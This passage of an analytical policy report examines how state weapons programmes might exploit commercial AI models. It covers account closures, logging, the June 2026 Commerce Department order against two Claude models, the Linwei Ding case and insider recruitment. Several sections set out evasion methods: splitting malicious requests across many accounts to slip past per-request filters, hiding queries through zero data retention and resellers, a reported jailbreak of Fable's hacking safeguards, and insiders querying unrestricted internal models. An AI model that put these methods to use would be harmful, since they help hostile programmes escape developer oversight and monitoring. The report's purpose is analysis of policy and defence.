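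The absence of published cases is slightly better evidence against crude misuse. If many weapons programmes were asking leading models direct questions about warheads, filters would probably catch some of them, and companies that want to show they are vigilant would have reason to publish at least one case. But we can infer almost nothing from it about a programme that gets help with its software through a plausible business.

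### Hacking compared with building a weapon

A cyber operation can succeed before the developer closes the account. The longest times in Anthropic's two examples from 2025 add up to about ten and a half hours for exploiting a weakness and extracting a database, not counting the work of moving between systems. Anthropic's investigation took ten days. In a criminal case from its 2026 report, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

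A weapons programme takes years because it has to obtain materials, build equipment and run tests, so the developer has much longer to notice it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a developer spots a customer and closes its accounts. An operation that lasts one month then has a 95% chance of finishing before that happens, while a programme that needs the model for three years has a chance of 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. The 5% is invented, and the real figure would change as the developer improved its monitoring and the customer learned to avoid it.

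That comparison makes account closure look more effective than it is. A weapons programme that loses an account keeps its work, may be able to open another account, and doesn't need the model every day. A team could use a model for two months to write simulation software, run the software on its own computers for a year, and then come back with new questions. Losing access to Claude for a fortnight also hardly matters if the programme is already waiting for special steel that is six months late.

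The customer may also be hard to spot. GTG-1002 attracted attention because it sent requests faster than any human could, whereas a few engineers asking dozens of questions a day look like any other small company. To catch them, a developer would have to rely on what they asked or who they were.

The model's mistakes hurt a weapons programme more than a hacking campaign. A hacker can test a supposedly stolen password in seconds and discard it if Claude made it up. An engineer who relies on a made-up material property may not find out until a part fails months later, and may then struggle to trace the failure to the model's answer. Skilled staff can catch many such errors with calculations or small experiments, which is another reason established programmes can use a model better than novices can.

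Hacking can supply a weapons programme with technology. The group linked to Midnight Blizzard stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days taking the system apart to learn how it worked. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. A state can therefore use a rented model to steal weapons technology that the model would refuse to help design, and the state keeps the stolen files after the developer closes the account. Filters for weapons questions would do little to prevent this, because the requests are about breaking into computers.

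### Would a secret programme risk the logs?

There is a good argument that a secret weapons programme would avoid a foreign company's model. The company can log customers' questions unless it has promised not to, its staff can examine suspicious conversations, and its government can ask or order it to share them. Even one question may reveal what a team is building, and several may reveal which problem it can't solve. Exposure could lead to sanctions, sabotage or a military strike. The programme would gain far more from a copy it could run in private, so developers would be right to worry most about theft of the weights.

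State users have revealed a lot about their operations through their requests to AI models. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations, from which OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that investigators then found online activity matching some of the tactics the user had described. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation in which users asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that disclosed how the operators tried to stay hidden.

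Anthropic learned even more personal details about a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates and knew that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic also writes that researchers in sensitive biology "inadvertently disclose secrets" and that these disclosures could give governments early warning.

But all these people used the models anyway. Some may not have thought about the logs, while others may have decided that the help was worth the risk. A local Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI to produce its daily briefings on dissidents, so its use of AI was office routine rather than one employee's carelessness. We hear only about users who got caught. A programme that avoided the models would leave no trace, so we can't tell how many the risk deters.

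It does seem to deter some uses. The Beijing cyber-warfare unit that used GPT-3.5 did not trust outside models with classified work. The user who built air-defence targeting software with Claude connected the software to a separate model they ran on an internal network, perhaps for the same reason.

Splitting a project into harmless-looking questions makes each conversation less revealing, which helps more against a filter that checks one request at a time than against an investigator who can read months of logs. One Iranian malware developer spread work across 16 single-operator organisations, each with free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into pieces. Anthropic still connected the accounts and worked out what the developer was building.

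Someone reading the logs will recognise a split-up project only if they have a reason to put the pieces together. If a programme divides its questions among three developers, none of them has the whole set. This secrecy makes the advice worse, because a model can't identify that a component will fail in use if the prompts leave out what the component is for. Experienced engineers can supply the missing context themselves, so again the programmes with the best staff lose the least.

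General engineering help is a bigger problem for the argument, because logs of it may expose little. Thousands of manufacturers could ask the same questions about heat flow, software bugs and supplier quotes. Anthropic met this difficulty with a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The company writes that such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. But this user also had Claude write briefings to a director that openly described how to evade European trade controls. Without those briefings, Anthropic would have seen mostly price enquiries and supplier lists.

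An intelligence service might still recognise something in such a log that a developer would miss. If it already suspected a firm of supplying a missile programme, even a routine question from that firm about a valve could be useful. But the developer would first have to pass the question on, and it could not realistically send a government every customer's questions about valves.

AI developers promise some customers not to keep their data, an arrangement called "zero data retention." Hospitals and law firms may need this to protect patients and clients, but it also removes the record that an investigator would search later. The platform that served virologists, including those behind the chikungunya proposal, used a zero data retention service to hide what its users asked. The platform's developers also used accounts outside that service to support their work. After Anthropic banned the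 accounts it had found, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that also offered zero data retention.

The promise is less useful to a government that takes secrecy seriously, because its scientists would have to trust a foreign company to delete their questions and trust that company's government not to secretly order it to keep them. A very cautious programme would stay away whatever the contract said, but a less cautious one would gain real protection from investigators. Buying through a reseller adds another risk. Anthropic found that resellers often save customers' conversations without telling them, and that some resellers sell those conversations.

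Requests sent to a domestic AI service may still reach a foreign company. In its September report, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of silently forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance data on a single person. That data, which included video from cameras outside military facilities in Chengdu, went to an American company instead. Requests forwarded by DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database, sent by someone handling data for an agency associated with the defence ministry. To be sure its questions stay secret, a programme has to run the model on its own computers, and for a closed model that requires the weights.

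## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Of the eight cases, this is the clearest attempt to close the account route by law. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and customers, and it depended on treating anyone who types a question into a hosted model as the recipient of an export. The department withdrew it after 18 days.

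### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June. The company had held Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking ability. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), someone close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable with the government beforehand and received approval to release it.

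Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

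Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time. An internet address gives a customer's rough location, but it can't distinguish an American working in Paris from a French colleague. Many people also use Claude through other companies' products, so Anthropic may never learn their names. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use the model without a licence. The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did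 not elaborate. Fable stayed unavailable until the department ended the whole order, which Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates to 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day.

### The stated danger and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He did not explain why, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic gathered from conversations with officials that they were worried about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards against helping hackers.

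Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

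Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak. With Fable, it aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch them quickly, which was why it kept customers' data for 30 days. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

Anthropic's strongest argument is the comparison with other models. If a Russian intelligence officer could get the same help from GPT-5.5, taking Fable away would deny him little. But a single demonstration shows only what one technique produced, and a skilled team might have got more out of Fable. Neither Anthropic nor the government published enough for outsiders to judge.

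Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models before the letter went out. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had made that evaluation, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre. The government has not published the evaluation or reconciled it with the approval that Anthropic's side says it received.

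### How a conversation became an export

The Commerce Department usually restricts exports through published rules and lists. It can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. The June letter took the same form but applied to every foreign national.

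Lutnick cited two grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- An existing regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

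Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation concerns particular countries and users, so it justifies refusing a Russian intelligence unit much more naturally than refusing a Canadian programmer. The worldwide ban therefore depended heavily on the emerging-technology power, which no court had examined in a case like this.

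The department also needed the models to be something export law controls. The law covers goods, software and "technology", which it defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not say which item Fable or Mythos was necessary for. The Biden administration's 2025 rule had covered model weights, but Mayer Brown writes that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology.

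The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another reading, in which each answer from a model might count as technology. If Claude gave a foreign engineer information necessary to make a controlled missile part, that answer would be an export however the engineer got it. An essay from the Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention individual answers. Rozenshtein's reading would suit a narrower rule against helping with weapons, but it would probably not cover most of the general programming and engineering help that a weapons programme could get from an ordinary account, because little of that information is specific to a controlled item.

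The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports, which counts showing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it, even if nothing leaves the country. Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to an Iranian colleague has exported it to Iran. Tech Policy Press points out that applying the rule to Claude treats access to an AI capability as equivalent to receiving controlled technical knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the colleague can memorise the chip design, while someone who uses Claude sees only its answers and learns almost nothing about how to build the model.

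Before June, BIS held that using software over the internet was not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A company could host a program on a US server and let foreigners use it, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown, writing about the order at the end of June, lists a third opinion from 2011 and notes that all three were still on the agency's website. BIS could change its position, but companies had relied on it for 17 years and BIS gave no warning before the change.

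The government could reply that people can copy a hosted model by distillation, so access does hand over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to compiled software, which a determined engineer can take apart to learn how it works. The law does not treat the possibility of reverse engineering as a release of the underlying technology, and the essay finds no reason to treat a chatbot differently. The distillation campaigns against Claude could yield only partial copies.

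Experts disagreed about whether the order was lawful. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority "plausible" and the facts murky. The specialists Reuters consulted doubted that the department could regulate remote access at all.

BIS largely avoided this problem in its November rule on rented computing power, because the chips it controls physically cross a border and nobody disputes that they are exports. That method would not work for Claude running on a server in Virginia, because the developer sends only answers abroad.

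### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion employs developers who work from Canada, so it would have lost some access even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The company argued that no existing export classification covered models hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also accused the government of exceeding its powers under the 2018 export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

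The court never decided the question. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The department ended the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case in July. The department can therefore use the same legal theory again, and another short order might also end before a judge could rule on it.

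A bill in Congress would settle part of the dispute. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence before a foreign person uses a controlled item through the cloud or another network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed it on 12 January by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill reached the Senate the next day, which is the latest action listed in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. It went to the Banking Committee, which already had a similar bill from two Republicans and two Democrats.

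Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. That is a reasonable inference, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have. Even if the bill passed, the government would still have to establish that an AI model is a controlled item and decide which foreigners to exclude, and developers would need a way to recognise them.

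### Would a nationality bar stop a front company?

If Anthropic had been given six months and had checked every user's passport, it would have excluded millions of people with no connection to foreign intelligence. A weapons laboratory could still have hired an American to use the models, just as it could hire a Singaporean to get round an ownership rule.

| User | Did the 12 June order forbid this use? | What would a passport check find? |
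|---|---|---|
| A Canadian developer at a US legal software company | Yes | A foreigner |
| A European protecting a hospital's network | Yes | A foreigner |
| A foreign safety researcher at Anthropic | Yes | A foreigner |
| A foreign weapons laboratory that logs in through a US citizen's company | Yes | A US citizen |
| A US citizen who types in the laboratory's questions and emails back the answers | Unclear, because the order restricted the models and not their answers | A US citizen |

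The order would still have had some effect on the American who rents out a login. Giving the laboratory access would have broken export law as well as Anthropic's terms of service, and US prosecutors can reach a businessman in Ohio far more easily than a reseller in Shenzhen. The threat of prison might deter some people from running such a company. But the government would still have to find the American, and his US passport would make his account look safer than it was.

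Someone who types in questions for the laboratory and sends back the answers is even harder to deal with. Existing export law might cover the answers if they contained controlled missile technology, but probably not if they explained how to speed up a simulation program.

A serious argument for a ban as broad as Lutnick's is that customers had already got round Anthropic's own ban on Chinese-controlled companies, so they might also have got round an order that named only China and Russia. If a hostile buyer can use an address in any country, excluding all foreign countries blocks more of those addresses than excluding two.

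A foreign buyer can get around the nationality rule by using an address in Texas. The account route to Fable closed in June only because of the total shutdown, which the department had not explicitly ordered. The shutdown covered only two models, so a state customer could keep using older Claude models or switch to OpenAI. A programme that mainly wanted help with routine software would have noticed little difference.

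The shutdown mostly affected people other than its intended targets. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that it hurt network defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift it. R Street Institute quoted a security researcher who had reviewed the findings behind the jailbreak report and thought Fable had been asked questions that "normal defenders would ask". Hackers and defenders look for the same faults in software, so the department could not take the ability away from hackers without also taking it from defenders.

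The order also prevented some of Anthropic's own staff from working on its newest models. This might have stopped a foreign employee from misusing a model for another government, but it would not have stopped an American employee recruited by the same government. Foreign employees also kept what they already knew about how Anthropic trains its models. The order may have made the safeguards harder to repair if any of the people who maintain them were foreign. After two weeks, the second letter let foreign staff work on Mythos again but left the restriction on Fable, the model with the reported jailbreak.

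The department already had a more precise tool. If an intelligence agency learned that a trading company was buying for a missile laboratory, BIS could name that company in a private letter and require a licence for any dealings with it, as it has done for chips. This would work against a front company run by US citizens, provided that hosted access counts as an export. Because the letter is private, the laboratory would not find out how it had been discovered. The method works only when the government knows whom to name, but the same limit applies to stopping the American with the passport.

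Secrecy was much less useful for a worldwide ban, because Anthropic had to explain the same evening why a product used by hundreds of millions of people had disappeared. The standard that the company had failed to meet remained secret. A bipartisan group of House members asked whether rival developers should expect the same treatment, according to Duncan (2026) in The Washington Post. The government had good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but it could have said how serious a jailbreak must be before it orders a model offline. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on a model's technical capabilities, using a category it keeps for new technologies.

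Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The secrecy makes this hard to rule out. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so its worries extended beyond Anthropic.

### The testing framework and the argument about licensing

The government has since relied on an arrangement it calls voluntary. An executive order signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter, directed agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also choose "trusted partners" to get the models early. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

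Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework around 1 August and decided to show it only to participating companies. In Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire, who wants stricter limits on selling US models to Chinese subsidiaries, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Legion's chief executive supported the suit in a sworn statement (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. They include the seven-page framework and a draft executive order that the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records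 on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), published on 6 November, found no court ruling on the refusal.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the result is licensing in practice. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for Lawfare, he asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. He makes his fuller case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), writing that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps add up to one. The government took Anthropic's models offline in June. OpenAI then gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration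 had given OpenAI a "green light" for the wider release.

Kessler gave Conner's argument its best support. When a congressman asked him what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that has heard this will not regard the framework as optional. The executive order's promise does not help much because it does not address export controls, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The government can truthfully say that the framework requires no licence and still use export law against a developer that stays out.

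Conner is persuasive about June and July, when the government decided who could use two companies' newest models and when. It is harder to tell whether the government has done the same with later releases, because the framework is secret and a developer that agrees to a delay may not announce it. The arrangement also lacks features of an ordinary licensing system, such as published criteria and decisions that companies can appeal. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review.

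The withheld records show that officials have moved from judging users by nationality to judging customers individually. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners may use a model before its release. The government says it chose these partners using confidential customer lists. It could therefore compare a developer's customers with what its intelligence agencies know, which a developer could not do alone or by checking passports.

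But the lists control only early access. A front company that isn't on one can sign up after the general release. For GPT-5.6, the government approved a wider launch 12 days after the limited preview, a short delay for a weapons programme expected to run for years.

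## The Linwei Ding case and the recruitment of AI staff

A government that vets all of a developer's customers still doesn't know what the developer's own staff will do. Engineers know how the company trains its models, and some can copy internal files or use versions of a model with fewer restrictions than customers get. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential documents and secretly took roles at two Chinese start-ups. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024. The documents concerned the computers that train AI models, not model weights, and a judge later found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government.

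### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that helped its data centres run AI tasks efficiently. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

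The secrets described Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and its systems built from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most other developers use. They also covered a network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. An engineer could learn from the documents how to build a machine that trains large models, but would still need the chips or a factory able to make them. The documents would therefore help China far more than a small state with neither.

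Ding's ties to Chinese companies began soon after the copying did. In June 2022 the chief executive of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to make software for managing clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups, accepted Zhisuan, and a MiraclePlus affiliate took a 7% stake. A Zhisuan document mentioned the team's experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

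In late 2023 Ding also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. The Chinese government uses such programmes to attract researchers abroad, offering salaries, research money and laboratory space. Ding wrote that his product would help China match the international level in computing infrastructure.

### How Google found out

Google did not notice the uploads for over a year. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time from China to a second personal account, and Google's security staff spotted them. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the roughly one thousand files he had taken earlier. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

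On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his California office on days when Ding was in China. Google had an alarm for employees who seemed to be in two places at once, but the indictment does not record whether it went off. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

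### The verdict and what remains of it

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that they did not have to prove that the government sponsored the theft. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the verdict as the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

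Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts on 20 August but let the theft counts stand. The problem for prosecutors was that they had placed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of Ding's interest in state customers dated from the following autumn. Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked with the government or that Ding planned to give it secrets. By late 2023 Ding had at most formed what the judge called "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

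On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Defence lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction.

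On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans can no longer buy significant amounts of shares or bonds in any of the five. The department did not have to prove whom Ding meant to help. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of US trade secrets. It had first used the act in February, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

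The case is weak evidence that China recruits AI engineers to steal. Ding's lawyers told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone. The case is better evidence of how much an employee can steal. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Google missed most of it for 19 months. A recruit trained by an intelligence service would probably be more effective.

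### Four kinds of recruitment

A state that wants help from a developer's staff can hire someone lawfully, pay an employee to copy files, have an employee question internal models on its behalf, or get its own people into the company under false names.

A state that lawfully hires an AI engineer gains that person's knowledge and skills. An engineer who has trained large models knows which methods work and which expensive experiments failed, and developers rarely publish their failed experiments. The engineer cannot legally pass on a former employer's trade secrets, but in practice these are hard to separate from ordinary skill.

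The value of that knowledge depends heavily on how much computing power the state has. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate holds, a recruit who brought methods two years ahead of a state's own would cut the computing power it needs by a factor of eight. A state with 10,000 suitable chips could then do work that would otherwise take 80,000. A state with 500 could do the work of 4,000, still far fewer than leading developers use. The estimate is an average over many improvements, some of which help only on large clusters, so the smaller state would probably gain less.

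The state that gains most from a recruit already has many chips but uses somewhat outdated methods. With the recruit's help, it could train a model that has no safeguards, and no foreign company would monitor its questions. A state with few chips would still do better to hire someone who can adapt an open-weight model.

A state that pays an employee to copy files gets details that nobody could memorise, such as chip specifications and source code, and might get the model weights if the employee has access to them. The state gains more directly when the files describe a weapon. The Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and tracking hypersonic missiles. He transferred more than 3,600 files from a company near Los Angeles. A programme with Gong's files could study those sensors straight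 away, whereas one with Ding's would have to build a supercomputer, train a model and then find a use for it.

A weapons programme could recruit a developer's employee to put its questions to internal models and pass back the answers, even if the programme had no chips. Developers' staff can often use a model before its release, and some need versions that do not refuse dangerous questions, for example to test what the model knows. This route avoids the filters that block the same questions from customers, but it reveals the programme's problems to the employee and leaves them in the company's records. It therefore suits a few difficult questions better than years of routine engineering. No developer appears to have published such a case, but Anthropic's nearly year-long gap in filtering its contractors' conversations suggests that internal users do not always get the same scrutiny as customers.

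North Korea has placed its own workers in many US companies. They apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed American identities. An accomplice in the United States keeps the employer's laptop at home and connects it to the internet, so the worker, often in China or Russia, appears to be logging in from an American address. Investigators call a house full of such machines a laptop farm. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. The next month a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran one, to 102 months in prison. Her scheme helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

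Most of these workers want the wages, some of which their government spends on weapons. United Nations experts estimated in 2024 that the scheme earned North Korea between $250 million and $600 million a year. A worker can also use the job to steal. In one case announced in June 2025, prosecutors said someone overseas had used a remote worker's laptop to open export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A worker placed at an AI developer in the same way might get access to code or an internal model. The North Korean cases show how easily a false identity can pass an ordinary hiring process, but they don't show that anyone has done this at a leading AI developer.

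### The Los Alamos precedent

States have long hired weapons scientists trained abroad. Strider Technologies' *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) tried to measure such hiring from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons and also does much unclassified science. Strider, which sells intelligence about foreign recruitment, took up the subject after a 2017 newspaper article reported that so many former Los Alamos scientists were doing military research in China that people called them the "Los Alamos Club".

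Strider Technologies found that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to support research there. International Business Times' *China Recruited Scientists From Top US Lab* reports that only 15 of them had been permanent staff, and that 13 of those 15 had joined Chinese government talent programmes. One of Strider's main examples was Chen Shiyi, who worked at Los Alamos in the 1990s and whom it linked to China's later work on hypersonics and aerodynamics.

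The numbers support a narrower conclusion than the one Strider draws. About nine in ten of the 162 were not permanent staff, and the total averages fewer than five people a year over 35 years. The total also means little without knowing how many Chinese scientists worked at the laboratory in the same period and stayed in the United States. A Strider representative spoke to Federal News Network of more than 163 former Los Alamos scientists "helping to advance Chinese military programs", but the published count covers people who returned to support "a variety of" research programmes, which may not all be military.

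China advanced in hypersonics after some specialists returned, but this does not prove that they caused the progress, because Chinese universities also trained many other engineers in those years and the government spent heavily on the field. Strider Technologies suggests that China has probably recruited in the same way from other US laboratories, but it bases this partly on evidence from a single laboratory with an unusual purpose. Strider states in its report, and again in the Japanese edition, that it does not imply illegal conduct by the people named.

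CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* challenges the broader assumption that a scientist's return is a loss for the host country and a large gain for China. Scientists may be more productive if they stay abroad, and they can still help Chinese research from there. On that view, counting returnees misses some of the help China receives. It is also a poor measure of the net loss to the United States, where many of these scientists did useful work for years.

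A specialist who leaves a weapons laboratory for a rival's programme can do harm, but if the job is lawful there is little to prosecute. AI developers face the same difficulty when staff leave with only their knowledge.

### Part 810 and its nearest AI equivalents

US nuclear law restricts help as well as goods. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Americans may not take part in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without authorisation from the secretary of energy. The Department of Energy applies this through a regulation, 10 CFR Part 810, which covers technology and assistance, including training, consulting and passing on working knowledge. An engineer can therefore break it without sending any documents.

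Part 810 separates low-risk help from high-risk help in advance. A US company can generally assist civilian reactor projects in a list of approved countries without asking each time, but it must report what it does. It needs specific permission to assist China and other countries not on the list. The most sensitive work, such as enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used fuel, requires permission even in an approved country. Published information and the results of fundamental research are exempt. Like the export rules behind the June order against Anthropic, Part 810 can also apply when an American shares technology with a foreigner inside the United States.

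The government has used the rule against Allen Ho, a US citizen and nuclear engineer who hired American specialists to help a Chinese state nuclear company without permission. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2017 and received a two-year prison sentence. Prosecutors did not need to show that he had stolen anything, because the unauthorised help was itself the offence.

No US rule this broad covers people who know how to train AI models. The closest is a Commerce Department regulation that requires "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States, to get a licence before knowingly supporting nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes in many countries. "Support" includes ordinary employment. An American engineer who knew he was adapting a model for an Iranian missile laboratory would need a licence even if the model was free to download. The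 rule would not normally stop him from teaching a commercial company to train better models, even if a weapons laboratory later used them.

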